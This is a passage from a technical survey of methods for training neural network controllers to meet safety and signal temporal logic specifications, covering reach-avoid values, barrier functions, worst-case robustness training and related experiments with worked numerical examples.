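Discounting makes the value pessimistic. In the three-state example, the value at the start falls from 0.1 to 0.086 with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9 it falls to −0.04, and the negative value wrongly marks the start as a failure. Hsu and colleagues prove that discounting never causes the opposite error of marking a failing state as a success, and that the errors disappear as γ approaches 1, so they raise γ gradually during training.

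That proof applies to the exact solution, which a trained network only approximates. Hsu and colleagues measured how often the learned value was positive but the learned controller failed. This false-success rate was 6.6% or 7.9% for a simulated car with three state variables, depending on how tightly the car could turn, and 20% for a lunar lander with six. They therefore recommend simulating the controller from a given state and relying on the outcome instead of the learned value. With an exact simulator, this eliminates false successes. A supervisor can run the same check before every command from another controller, and switch to the reach-avoid controller if the simulated run fails.

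Simulation is less conclusive when the system has an opponent or a disturbance, because the simulated opponent may be too weak. Hsu and colleagues trained two cars against each other, an attacker heading for a target and a defender trying to catch the attacker. They then tried tens of thousands of preset manoeuvres for the defender. At least one of these manoeuvres stopped the attacker in 33% of the sampled starts where it had beaten the trained defender.

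Two papers from 2026 replace the yes-or-no verdict with probabilities. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use random simulations to bound how far trajectories from neighbouring starts drift apart, and derive a cautious estimate of the value from this bound. Their formula requires about 1,600 simulations to find, with 99.9% confidence, a bound that at most 1% of random cases exceed. The 1% applies across the distribution they draw the starts from, so individual starts can still fail. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely for plants with random dynamics.

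### What happens after arrival

The reach-avoid value depends only on the states up to arrival at the goal. Suppose the three-state trajectory continues to a fourth state with a safety margin of −0.5, because the car rolls through its bay into the wall. The value at the start is still 0.1, but the specification "always safe and eventually at the goal" gives the extended trajectory a score of −0.5.

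Sometimes a system only has to stay safe until it reaches its goal. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a car that must not enter a junction until it has reached a point where other traffic can see it. For parking, safety has to continue after arrival. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) introduces a value function for this case, called "reach-always-avoid". One way to compute such a value is to first find S(x), the best safety margin that the system can maintain forever from x, and then replace goal(x) in the recursion with the smaller of goal(x) and S(x). Arriving in the bay too fast to avoid a crash then no longer counts as success.

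Requiring the system to stay in the target is stricter still. A car in the middle of its bay at 20 m with a speed of 6 m/s will overshoot to 26 m one second later, whatever the controller does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (Chenevert, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore first finds the part of the target where the system can remain safely forever, then trains a controller to reach that part.

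For the first step, let m(x) be the smaller of goal(x) and safe(x). The value to learn is

H(x) = min( m(x), γ · H(x′) )

Here x′ is the next state under the controller's best command and the worst case of a bounded disturbance such as wind. If the system can stay safely in the target forever, every margin stays positive, but discounting shrinks the margins towards zero, so H(x) = 0. Otherwise H(x) is negative.

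H is zero throughout the region the system should reach, so using it directly as the goal margin in the second step would give no reward for getting there. Chenevert and colleagues instead use the original goal(x) wherever H(x) = 0 and keep H's negative values elsewhere. They then solve a discounted reach-avoid recursion with this margin. The finished controller uses the reaching policy until the system enters the region where it can stay, then switches to the staying policy.

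The networks were trained with deep deterministic policy gradients, a reinforcement learning method in which one network estimates values and another outputs commands. A separate network produces the disturbance. The table compares the resulting controllers with ones trained only to reach the goal and avoid unsafe states, using 1,000 starting states for each system.

| | Air taxi, 18 state variables | Tractor beside a moving harvester, 5 state variables |
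|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid controller: reaches the target safely | 98.9% | 100% |
| Reach-avoid controller: also stays there | 0% | 73.5% |
| Two-step controller: reaches and stays | 93.0% | 99.3% |

The reach-avoid controller flies the air taxi toward the target at full speed, and the taxi cannot brake hard enough to stop inside it. The two-step controller starts to slow the taxi earlier. Training each value function took about two to three hours on one graphics card.

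These rates come from simulation against disturbances that the method had learned, and the attacker-defender experiment shows that a learned opponent can be much weaker than the worst case. The starting states came from the set that the two-step method had identified as solvable, yet 7% of the air taxi's starts still failed. Chenevert and colleagues warn that errors in H grow when the second step builds on it. The region where the system can stay is the set where H is exactly zero, so a small error near its edge can make the controller switch too early.

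### Barrier functions and a safe expert

With a good model of the plant, a controller can enforce safety through an inequality on each command. A barrier function h(x) is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. Safety follows if its rate of change ḣ satisfies

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all.

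Suppose a boat is d metres from a wall, and let h = d and α(h) = h. The command u is the boat's speed towards the wall in m/s, and a current w of up to 0.1 m/s pushes the boat towards or away from the wall. Then ḣ = −u + w, and the inequality must hold for the worst current, w = −0.1. This gives u ≤ d − 0.1, so the boat may approach at up to 1.9 m/s when it is two metres from the wall and must stop when it is ten centimetres away.

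Often the command u, such as an acceleration or a steering rate, does not affect ḣ directly and appears only in the second derivative of h. The usual solution applies the same idea twice. Define ψ = ḣ + α₁(h) and choose commands for which ψ̇ ≥ −α₂(ψ). If ψ and h both start non-negative, this keeps ψ non-negative, which in turn keeps h non-negative. Suppose the boat's command is its acceleration, there is no current, and both functions α are the identity. Then ψ is the boat's distance d minus its speed v, and the condition becomes u ≤ d − 2v. At a distance of 10 m, a boat moving at 4 m/s may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s², but one moving at 6 m/s must brake at 2 m/s² or more.

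Yaghoubi, working with Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, used this method to steer a boat at a constant speed of 1 past five round obstacles to a goal. The state consists of the position and the heading, the command is the turning rate, and wind and currents push the boat by up to 0.1 in each direction. At every step, the controller does the following:

1. For each obstacle, compute the worst disturbance, which is a small optimisation problem because w enters the second derivative quadratically.
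2. Compute the turning rate that would point the boat towards the goal.
3. Find the turning rate closest to this one that satisfies all five inequalities.

The last step is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. Many such controllers also include a Lyapunov constraint, which makes a measure of the distance to the goal decrease. Yaghoubi left out this constraint and put the desired heading in the cost instead, so the remaining constraints address safety but do not guarantee that the boat reaches the goal.

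The safety guarantee also has gaps. The disturbance appears in ḣ, so the second derivative of h contains the disturbance's rate of change, which the derivation omits. The proof therefore covers a steady current but not gusts. The initial set is also a problem because it includes the position (8, 5) with every heading, and the third obstacle is centred at (7, 4.75) with a radius of about 0.63. If the boat starts at (8, 5) pointing straight at that centre, ψ is about −0.7 even without any disturbance, so the proof does not apply. At this heading, turning has no immediate effect on the second derivative of h, and no command satisfies the inequality. A different choice of α₁ and α₂ could bring such starts within the proof, as Yaghoubi notes in general terms.

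### Copying the expert with a network

Solving several optimisation problems at every step may take too long on board, so Yaghoubi trained a neural network to copy the quadratic program. Recording the expert's trajectories and fitting a network to them is not enough, because small errors take the boat to states that the expert never visited, where the network has no data and makes larger errors. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, addresses this by collecting data where the network itself takes the system. Yaghoubi's version works as follows:

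1. Run the expert from a random sample of starting states and record each state together with the expert's command.
2. Train a first network on these pairs.
3. In round i, drive the boat with a weighted average of the two commands, giving the expert the weight pⁱ and the network the rest, where p is between 0 and 1.
4. At every state visited, ask the expert what it would have done, and add the answer to the data.
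5. Retrain the network on all the data and start the next round.
6. After the last round, keep the network that does best on separate validation data.

With p = 0.5, the expert's weight would be 50% in the first round and below 0.1% by the tenth. The expert can be slow, since all of this happens before deployment.

The network received the sine and cosine of the heading instead of the angle, because the angle jumps from π to −π even though the two headings are the same. Yaghoubi reports that the network imitated the expert successfully after eleven rounds. In the plotted trajectories, it steered the boat past the obstacles to the goal under random disturbances. Yaghoubi gives no failure rates, and random disturbances are a milder test than the worst case the expert was designed for.

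The expert's safety proof does not automatically apply to the copy, because it requires the inequality to hold at every state. When the route to the goal conflicts with an obstacle, the expert picks a command exactly at the inequality's limit, so even a small error in the wrong direction violates it. In the boat example with the wall, the expert's limit at two metres is 1.9 m/s, and a network that outputs 1.95 m/s breaks the condition. This may not cause a collision, but the proof no longer rules one out. Giving the expert a stricter inequality would leave room for errors, but restoring the guarantee would also require a proven bound on the network's error over all relevant states. A low average error on validation data does not provide that bound.

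### Building the constraints into the network

Another option, used in BarrierNet, is to keep the quadratic program as the last layer of the network. The earlier layers output a preferred command, and the last layer replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the barrier inequalities. Because the program's solution is differentiable, gradients can pass through it during training, so the earlier layers learn to account for the correction.

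*Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* extends BarrierNet from safety to tasks with deadlines by letting the barrier change over time. Suppose a robot starts 5 m outside a circular region that it must enter within two seconds. The barrier allows it to be up to 6 m outside at first, up to about 3 m after one second, and 0 m at the deadline. A robot that stays within this shrinking limit will enter the region in time. One network sets how the limit shrinks for each starting state, another supplies the preferred command, and a third adjusts how quickly the robot may approach each limit.

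The guarantee holds only while the quadratic program has a solution. A robot with weak motors may be unable to satisfy all the inequalities at once, so training also rewards a margin that indicates whether a solution exists. This makes failure less likely but does not rule it out. In the experiments, the main phase of training also treated the acceleration limits as part of the score, not as hard constraints.

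In the main test, a simulated robot moving in a plane had to visit two regions in order within five seconds while avoiding two obstacles. The best average robustness during 500 rounds of training was about 0.45 when the approach rates stayed fixed along each trajectory, 0.6 when they could vary, and 0.7 when they could vary and training also rewarded feasibility. All ten plotted trajectories satisfied the task in both versions with varying rates.

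Several trajectories of the fixed-rate version went through an obstacle, even though it also had the safety constraints built in. This is probably because the proof assumes continuous control, while the program runs only every 0.1 seconds and the robot holds each command in between. The paper names this gap as a limitation and leaves it for future work. Users of such a layer should check the trajectory between samples or tighten the constraints to allow for the delay.

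*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) works in discrete time, which avoids this particular mismatch between proof and implementation. It needs a set of safe states from which some command always leads back into the set. It also needs a piecewise affine plant, meaning one described in each region of the state space by a linear formula plus a constant. From these it computes which commands keep the next state in the set. These commands can form several separate pieces, each with flat sides.

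For example, let x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and let the safe states be those from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3. At x = 1.2, the permitted commands form two pieces, one from −4.2 to −2.2 and the other from −0.2 to 1.8. If the network outputs −1, the next state is 0.2, which is unsafe, so ShardNet changes the command to −0.2, the closest permitted value. When there are many pieces, finding the closest piece takes time, so a second network estimates the distance to each piece and selects one. A bad selection makes the controller perform worse, but it stays safe because every piece contains only permitted commands.

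Chung and Kousik tested the method on a double integrator, a point whose acceleration is set by the controller. The controller had to imitate a given control law as closely as safety allowed. A network trained in the ordinary way matched the law almost perfectly but violated the safety constraints. Repairing that network after training made it safe, with a loss of 0.8. ShardNet stayed safe throughout training and reached a loss of 0.3.

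In a second experiment, another neural network defined the safe set, and the safety of the permitted commands depended on that set. With a set that Chung and Kousik had verified, none of the 3,000 simulated trajectories violated the constraints over ten steps. With an unverified set, 0.667% of the trajectories entered unsafe states, and in 0.167% ShardNet found no command that would keep the system in the set.

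Scale is the main obstacle. For the double integrator, which has only two state variables, and a safe set defined by a network with 64 hidden neurons, the description of the permitted commands needed between 5,325 and 13,251 pieces. ShardNet also solves an optimisation problem at every step, which loses some of the speed that makes neural network controllers attractive. Its constraints keep the system in the safe set, but progress towards the goal depends on the training objective. If no permitted command exists, ShardNet returns nothing and the system needs a backup controller.

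## Training for the worst starting state

Barrier functions and safe sets help only if someone can construct them for the task, but every STL formula has a robustness score. In *Worst-case Satisfaction of STL Specifications Using Feedforward Neural Network Controllers*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2019) train directly on this score. They try to raise the lowest score across starting states, whereas Dutta and colleagues add up the costs of all the starting states in a batch.

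### The objective

Take a formula whose horizon is k steps, and let ρ(x₀, W) be the score of the trajectory that starts at x₀ under a network with weights W. The problem is to find the weights that achieve

max over W of ( min over x₀ in X₀ of ρ(x₀, W) )

The inner minimum is the worst-case robustness. The same weights must serve every starting state, so a gain from one start is worth nothing if it pushes another start below the current minimum. Training on the average can prefer a different controller, as in this example with three starts:

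| | Start 1 | Start 2 | Start 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.030 | −0.02 |
| Controller B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.01 |

Controller A has the better average but fails from the third start. For a similar reason, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) avoids maximising expected robustness, because a few trajectories with very high scores can offset frequent violations.

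X₀ usually contains infinitely many states, so simulation alone cannot evaluate the inner minimum. Yaghoubi and Fainekos train on a small finite sample, often the corners and centre of X₀. After training, they search the rest of X₀ for violations and add any violating states to the sample. They apply the log-sum-exp smoothing to both the minimum over starting states and the formula. Computing the gradients requires a differentiable model of the plant. The network may receive the full state or only some measurements.

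### A first controller from evolutionary search

Gradient steps improve a controller locally, so the result depends on where they begin. Yaghoubi and Fainekos choose the initial weights with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which needs no derivatives. It draws a population of candidate weight vectors from a normal distribution and simulates each one. Then it moves the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates and stretches it in the directions that led to improvement.

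In this stage the objective is the sum of the scores over the sample. The sum suits a broad search because progress from any start raises it, while the minimum rises only if the worst start improves. For a network with n weights, the population size is 10 × (4 + 3 ln n), with the logarithmic term rounded. A network with 199 weights therefore has 200 candidates per generation, which takes 1,000 simulations with five sample starts.

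In the experiments, evolutionary search alone did not find good weights, but it usually came close, and gradient training worked well from there. The weights from the first stage may still fail from some starting states, either because those states were not in the sample or because high scores from other states outweighed their low scores in the sum.

### Raising the score of one trajectory

Let ρ̃ be the smoothed score of a trajectory x(0), …, x(k). The weights do not appear in it directly. They affect it through the states, which have to obey the closed loop. Lagrange multipliers deal with such constraints by adding a term for each step:

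J = ρ̃(x(0), …, x(k)) + Σ λ(t+1) · [ f(x(t), N(x(t), W)) − x(t+1) ], summed over t = 0, …, k−1

On any simulated trajectory the square brackets are zero, so J equals the score whatever values the multipliers λ have. That leaves us free to choose convenient ones. A small change in the weights shifts all the later states, and we choose the multipliers so that these shifts cancel out of the change in J. The last state appears only in the score and in the last bracket, which gives the terminal condition

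λ(k) = ∂ρ̃/∂x(k)

Every earlier state also appears in the bracket for the following step, which gives a recursion that runs backwards in time:

λ(t) = ∂ρ̃/∂x(t) + λ(t+1) · (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂N/∂x)

Only the direct effect of the weights on each command now remains. The score therefore rises, for a small enough step, if the weights move in the direction

ΔW = Σ λ(t+1) · ∂f/∂u · ∂N/∂W, summed over t = 0, …, k−1

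unless this sum is zero. The multiplier λ(t) has a simple meaning. It is the rate at which the final score changes if something nudges the state at step t and the closed loop then runs on as usual.

In a simple example, the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and the network is reduced to the single-weight rule u = −wx, with w = 0.5. From 4, the state goes to 2 and then to 1. If the score is 0.5 − x(2), its value is −0.5. The terminal condition gives λ(2) = −1, and the recursion gives λ(1) = −1 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.5. The two steps contribute (−0.5) × (−4) = 2 and (−1) × (−2) = 2, so ΔW = 4. Differentiating the score 0.5 − 4(1 − w)² directly also gives 4. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.54 lowers the final state to about 0.85 and raises the score to about −0.35.

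This method is backpropagation through time, the standard way of training recurrent networks, derived in terms of optimal control. Dutta and colleagues train with the same kind of gradient but a different objective, so Yaghoubi and Fainekos's method differs mainly in how it combines the starting states.

### Combining the starting states

Each start in the sample has its own direction ΔW. Yaghoubi and Fainekos sum these directions, weighting each by the derivative of the soft minimum with respect to that start's score. For scores of −0.02, 0.01 and 0.05 at α = 100, the three exponentials are e² = 7.39, e⁻¹ = 0.37 and e⁻⁵ = 0.007. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.952, 0.047 and 0.001. The failing start gets almost all the weight, and the third gets so little that the algorithm can skip its backward pass to save time. At α = 10 the weights would be 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, which is close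 to training on the average.

Yaghoubi and Fainekos argue that updating only on the worst starting state ignores the effect on the others, so the minimum score may fall and training may oscillate between two starts. These problems arise when starts tie for worst or when the step is too large. If one start is strictly the worst, a small enough step along its gradient raises the minimum, because such a step cannot push the other scores below it.

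Suppose two weights, v and w, give one start the score v + 2w and another the score v − 2w. At v = 0 and w = 0.01, the scores are 0.02 and −0.02. A gradient update on the second start alone, with step size s, changes them to 0.02 − 3s and −0.02 + 5s. The minimum is highest at s = 0.005, where both scores are 0.005. If s is above 0.0133, the minimum ends up lower than before the update. Once the scores are equal, a step along either start's gradient lowers the other start's score, and therefore the minimum, although raising v alone would improve both. The soft minimum weights the two gradients equally at the tie, so their w components cancel and the update raises only v.

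In their algorithm, ties between worst starts are a bigger problem than oscillation. The first trial step is proportional to the size of the weight vector. If it improves the worst-case score, the algorithm tries larger steps until the improvement stops. If it fails, the algorithm tries smaller ones, and after a preset number of failures it reports a local optimum. Because the algorithm accepts only improvements, it would not oscillate if it updated on the worst start alone. It would take ever smaller steps towards a tie and stop there, even when better weights were nearby.

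Yaghoubi and Fainekos state as a proposition that a small enough step in the weighted direction improves the minimum. This holds for the soft minimum over the sampled starts, unless the direction is zero, which happens at a local optimum. The lowest smoothed score can still fall while the soft minimum rises, but by less than ln(n)/α for n starts, which is about 0.011 for three starts and α = 100. The proposition does not cover starts outside the sample.

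The weighting also depends on the sample size. Damera and colleagues give a formula for the weight that log-sum-exp puts on one violating time step among many satisfactory ones, and the same arithmetic applies to starting states. If one start scores 0.03 below n others that all score the same, its weight at α = 100 is 1/(1 + n·e⁻³). This weight is 0.91 when n = 2 and 0.02 when n = 1000. A large sample therefore needs a larger α, or a soft minimum that gives no weight to scores far above the minimum.

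### Two goals and an obstacle

Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested the gradient method without the evolutionary search on a car with three state variables, its two position coordinates and its heading. The network sets the speed, between 0 and 5, and the steering angle, up to 45 degrees either way. Within 40 steps of 0.05 seconds, the car must visit one square and then another, and stay out of an obstacle:

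F[1,40](goal 1 and F(goal 2)) and G[1,40](not in the obstacle)

The car always starts at (6, 8), but its heading varies. The narrow range of headings is −135 to −112.5 degrees, and the wide range is −135 to −90 degrees, where −90 degrees points straight down the map. Goal 1 is the square from (3, 0) to (4, 1), goal 2 is the square from (5, 3) to (6, 4), and the obstacle is the square from (1, 2) to (4, 5).

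The deadline is tight because the car can cover only 10 units at full speed in the time allowed, and the shortest route that touches both goals is about 9.5 units long, even for a car that could turn on the spot. If the goal margins are distances to the edges of the squares, no controller can score more than about 0.12.

The network had two hidden layers of five neurons each, with 62 trainable parameters. Yaghoubi and Fainekos drew random weights 20 times and kept the set with the best minimum over three headings. They then trained on both ends and the midpoint of the range, with α = 100.

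| | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the range of headings | 22.5° | 45° |
| Training iterations until all three sample starts satisfied the formula | 8 | 576 |
| Times the later search found a violating start | 0 | 2 |

Doubling the range of headings took 72 times as many iterations, and the score improved only with much smaller steps. This may be because cars in the wide range have to turn in different directions. The direct line from the start to the near corner of goal 1 has a heading of about −106 degrees. Every car in the narrow range has to turn left to follow it, but some cars in the wide range have to turn right. One small network must learn both responses, and a change that helps one end of the range can hurt the other.

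In the wide case, the network satisfied the formula from all three sample headings, but the search found two headings between them from which it failed. Retraining on those two headings removed both failures, and the search found no others.

The smoothing error is also large for this task. With α = 100, a soft maximum over 40 samples can exceed the true maximum by 0.037, nearly a third of the best possible score, and the formula nests several such operations. In a similar test with a simulated wheeled robot, Damera and colleagues required the log-sum-exp score to be at least zero, and the optimiser returned a path that cut 5.8 cm into a forbidden region. Computing the exact score as well takes almost no extra computation, and the decision to stop training should be based on that score.

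A network that receives only the current state has no memory. This probably did no harm here, because the car heads down the map before goal 1 and up the map after it, so its heading indicates which goal comes next. If a drone can hover at the same point before and after visiting the first goal, its state there doesn't indicate which goal comes next. Yaghoubi and Fainekos acknowledge that some formulas need extra inputs or a controller with memory.

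### Longer horizons

The vehicle task lasts 40 steps. Repeated multiplication is already a problem for Dutta and colleagues' method, and over hundreds of steps it can make the gradient vanish or explode. Hashemi and colleagues trained for the same objective over a sample of starting states, but changed the gradient calculation to handle tasks of up to 1,500 steps.

The main idea is controller dropout. In each backward pass, the network stays active at only a few randomly chosen steps, for example steps 0, 1, 3 and 6. The other steps are frozen, meaning that a constant equal to the recorded command replaces the network. The simulated trajectory stays the same, but the gradient changes. At a frozen step, the term ∂f/∂u · ∂N/∂x disappears from the recursion, and the step contributes nothing to ΔW. Repeating the process with new random choices lets other steps contribute.

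Frozen steps still multiply the gradient by ∂f/∂x. In the car model Hashemi and colleagues use for their main comparison, the commands set speed and heading directly, so this factor leaves the gradient unchanged. For a plant that is unstable by itself, the factor could still make the gradient explode.

They also use the fact that the exact score always equals the margin of one predicate at one time step. Their algorithm always includes this critical step among the active ones and differentiates only that margin. An update can make a different predicate or step critical and lower the score, much as an update on the worst start can make another start the worst. When this happens, the algorithm tries smaller updates, and if none helps, it switches to a smoothed score that depends on all the predicates.

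In the comparison, the car had to reach a square goal near the end of the horizon and avoid an obstacle on the way. The map grew in proportion to the horizon. The table gives the number of iterations until the score became positive, or the best score if it never did within about 8,000 iterations.

| Horizon in steps | Plain gradient | Plain gradient with dropout | Full algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
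| 10 | 34 | 11 | 6 |
| 50 | 73 | 53 | 20 |
| 100 | 152 | 105 | 204 |
| 500 | failed (−1.59) | 3,237 | 2,569 |
| 1,000 | failed (−11.49) | failed (−88.42) | 812 |

Dropout alone was enough at 500 steps but not at 1,000. The plain gradient is the better choice for short tasks. At 100 steps it took 9 seconds, compared with 113 with dropout and 79 for the full algorithm. Each entry comes from one run with one starting state, so small differences mean little, and the experiment does not test worst-case performance.

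In a second task, a drone had to fly past a building and land on a moving platform within 1,500 steps. Training sampled several starting states, the eight corners and the centre of X₀, and took 84 iterations and a little over seven minutes on a laptop. Without dropout, the score was still −4.52 after 300 iterations. With dropout but without the critical step, it was −0.74. The algorithm can also use a rough path as a hint, but it succeeded in 107 iterations without one.

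Each iteration of this algorithm works on a single start, either a random one or the one with the lowest score, and mostly evaluates an update on that start alone. The printed stopping test also checks only the current start. For worst-case training, a user should therefore compute the scores of the whole sample before accepting the result.

Hashemi and colleagues then tested each controller on 100,000 random starts. If at least 99,991 of them succeed, the probability of success from a new random start is at least 99.98%, with 99.5% confidence. Although the training objective is a minimum, this bound is probabilistic, so there could still be a small region of X₀ from which the controller always fails.

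They also measured the benefit of feedback by comparing a network with a precomputed sequence of commands on a noisy task with two goals. With both trained without noise, the network succeeded in 65.4% of 1,000 runs and the precomputed sequence in 3.7%. Training with noise raised these figures to 94.4% and 5.4%. Their networks receive the time step as an extra input, which partly makes up for the missing memory.

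### When the score gives too little guidance

Reinforcement learning can train controllers for plants without a differentiable model, but a single robustness score at the end of a long trajectory gives little information about which commands were good. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) splits the formula into subgoals with definite times. For the task "visit A and visit B within 160 steps", one possible schedule is to reach A at step 35 and B at step 120. The controller can then receive rewards during the trajectory for getting closer to the current subgoal and for completing it, and a penalty for entering forbidden regions.

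The controller receives the schedule as an input, together with the time, a counter of completed subgoals and flags that record violations. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total reward from a starting state and a schedule. Training concentrates on schedules with high predicted reward, but includes random ones so that early errors in the critic do not narrow the search too soon. Before each run, the system samples many schedules and follows the one with the highest predicted reward.

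Meng and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what mattered, using ten tasks for a point moving in a plane:

| Inputs beyond the state | Rewards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time and flags | Robustness score only | 11.7% |
| Time and flags | Score and penalty for violations | 46.9% |
| Time and flags | Score, penalty and distance to subgoal | 84.6% |
| Time only | Score, penalty and distance to subgoal | 47.5% |
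| None | Score, penalty and distance to subgoal | 11.4% |
| All | All | 89.0% |

Memory and frequent rewards were both essential. The first row does not show that the robustness score is a poor objective for gradient training, because a gradient through the plant model also indicates how each command should change. Meng and colleagues tested gradient training separately, using the method from *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* as a baseline. It did well on a robot arm with seven joints, much worse on a drone with 12 state variables, and failed completely on a four-legged robot with 29. They suspect that the simulator's approximate gradients caused the failure on the legged robot, whose real dynamics are not differentiable. Their own method succeeded in 86.5% of drone tests and 61.6% of legged-robot tests.

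On the simple point system, however, the gradient baseline kept its success rate as the horizon grew to 1,000 steps, while several reinforcement learning baselines got much worse. Plain gradient training therefore does not always fail over long horizons. In Hashemi and colleagues' failed runs, the car also had to cross a much larger map.

TGPO maximises the probability of success over starting states, so it gives the worst one no extra weight. It does not handle "or" or "always eventually", and Meng and colleagues tested it with at most five adjustable times. Bozkurt and colleagues give the controller memory in a more general way. They translate the formula into an automaton with a clock and add the automaton's current locations and clock values to the controller's input. They prove that a controller with the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

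Poor starting weights remain a problem even with good gradients. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (Zheng, Vasile and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training 64 networks together. Every network follows gradients of the smoothed robustness from the start, whereas Yaghoubi and Fainekos use their population first and gradients afterwards. Networks that behave alike share their gradients, and a repulsion term pushes them apart so that they try different solutions.

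In one simulated task, a drone had to wait in one region for 0.6 seconds, enter a second region within the next two seconds, and then return home. The best network from the population, chosen on separate validation cases, succeeded in 87.7% of tests on average. A single network trained with the same gradients never succeeded. The comparison favours the population, because each of its 64 networks received as many simulations as the single network. Training the same population with gradients of a partial-progress reward, which the team generated with the coding agent Codex, gave a success rate of 45.2%.

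Zheng and colleagues maximise the average robustness over random starts. Their results on this task had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between training runs. On a real drone, a controller trained only in simulation completed 37 of 60 attempts at a simpler task, in which a signal indicated which of two regions to avoid at first and then enter.

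## How the two kinds of training differ, and when to use which

Dutta et al. and Yaghoubi and Fainekos both require the controller to succeed from every initial state in X₀. Their methods differ in the quantity that training improves and in the check that follows.

| | Dutta and colleagues | Yaghoubi and Fainekos |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Reachability or region stability | Any STL formula with a finite horizon |
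| Horizon | k steps in training, all future time in the proof of region stability | The formula's horizon, in training and in the check |
| Plant model | Neural network fitted to data | Known differentiable equations |
| Starting states in training | New random batch of about 50 at each step | Small fixed sample, plus failures found later |
| How their scores combine | Sum | Soft minimum |
| Check after training | Proof over all of X₀ | Search for a violating start |
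| If the check fails | No new training data | The violating start joins the sample |

Several of these choices are interchangeable. Both gradient calculations work with any differentiable plant, whether it is a fitted network or a set of equations. Only the proof needs the plant to be a network, because Sherlock's constraints describe ReLU layers. Dutta and colleagues also point out that a smoothed robustness score could serve as the loss for any STL formula.

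Yaghoubi and Fainekos suggest that a proof could also follow their training. Their networks use S-shaped functions, which Sherlock cannot represent exactly, so anyone who wants to combine the methods should choose ReLU layers before training. Two extra ReLUs are enough to clip a command to the actuator's limits.

How a method chooses its starting states matters as well as how it combines them. If a controller fails on 1% of X₀, a random batch of 50 states contains a failing one about 40% of the time, and that state supplies one of the 50 terms in the sum. A fixed sample of the corners and centre of X₀ may never include a failing state.

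Later work has not settled on one objective. *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet* (2023) maximises the expected result over a distribution of starting states, and its successor, *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, draws new random starting states at every gradient step. Hashemi and colleagues write their objective as a minimum over sampled starting states but then describe it as the expected robustness, which can favour a different controller.

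### When the average and the minimum disagree

Suppose controller A scores 0.9 from four starts and −0.1 from a fifth, while controller B scores 0.2 from all five. A has the higher average (0.7 against 0.2) even though it violates the specification from the fifth start, while B has the higher minimum (0.2 against −0.1). A weighted average would rank B higher only if the fifth start had more than 70% of the weight.

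Controller A actually violates the specification, so it cannot be verified. Controller B can be verified even with somewhat loose bounds. For example, if the specification is to avoid an obstacle and the score is the distance to it, the proof for B still succeeds when the computed sets extend up to 0.2 beyond the true ones.

Even so, Dutta and colleagues trained on the sum and reported stability proofs for all seven benchmarks. This probably worked because each task was to converge to a region around the origin, where a change that helps one start usually helps the others. The choice of objective matters more when a change that helps some starts hurts others, as when Yaghoubi and Fainekos used a wide range of headings and some cars had to turn left and others right.

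### A start from which no controller succeeds

The minimum has a weakness of its own. A car that closes on the one ahead at 10 m/s, with brakes that manage only 1.5 m/s², needs 33 metres to match its speed. If the gap is 30 metres, every controller crashes. Suppose the best possible score from such a start is −0.3, and two controllers both achieve it:

| | Starts 1 to 4 | Start 5 | Average | Minimum |
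|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller C | 0.5 each | −0.3 | 0.34 | −0.3 |
| Controller D | −0.1 each | −0.3 | −0.14 | −0.3 |

Controller D fails from all five starts, yet its minimum score equals C's and cannot be raised. The other four starts do not affect training. A milder version of the same problem occurs when one start can succeed only narrowly. Once that start reaches its best score, widening the margins at the other starts does not raise the minimum.

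Raising any score raises the soft minimum a little, so in theory it avoids the tie. But with α = 100, each of D's first four starts gets a weight of about two billionths, which is effectively zero. With α = 5, each would get 15%.

Researchers in robust optimisation call this problem a lack of Pareto optimality. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, argued that worst-case optimisation may not produce Pareto optimal solutions, even for linear problems. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) found in a facility-location example that such solutions can do significantly better outside the worst case.

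Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a simple remedy, which is to choose a solution with the highest sum among those with the best minimum. He proves that the result is Pareto optimal, and his proof depends only on the list of scores, so it also applies to starting states. In the example, this rule picks C. Maximising a sum with positive weights also gives a Pareto optimal solution, but controller A can be Pareto optimal and still fail.

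The tie-break can fail when success is impossible from one of the starts. If the first example had a sixth start from which A and B both scored −0.3, their minimums would tie and the rule would pick A for its higher sum, even though B succeeds from every start where success is possible. Comparing the second-lowest scores before the sums would pick B.

When Yaghoubi and Fainekos's algorithm cannot repair a failing start, it reports failure. The start may be impossible, meaning that no commands would succeed from it, but the cause may also be an unsuitable network, a lack of memory or poor weights. One can check by optimising a sequence of commands for that start alone, without the controller. If the sequence succeeds, the start is possible and the controller is at fault. If it fails, the start is probably impossible, though the optimiser may have missed a solution.

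So, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, build such a test into training. Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, draws starts from three sources:

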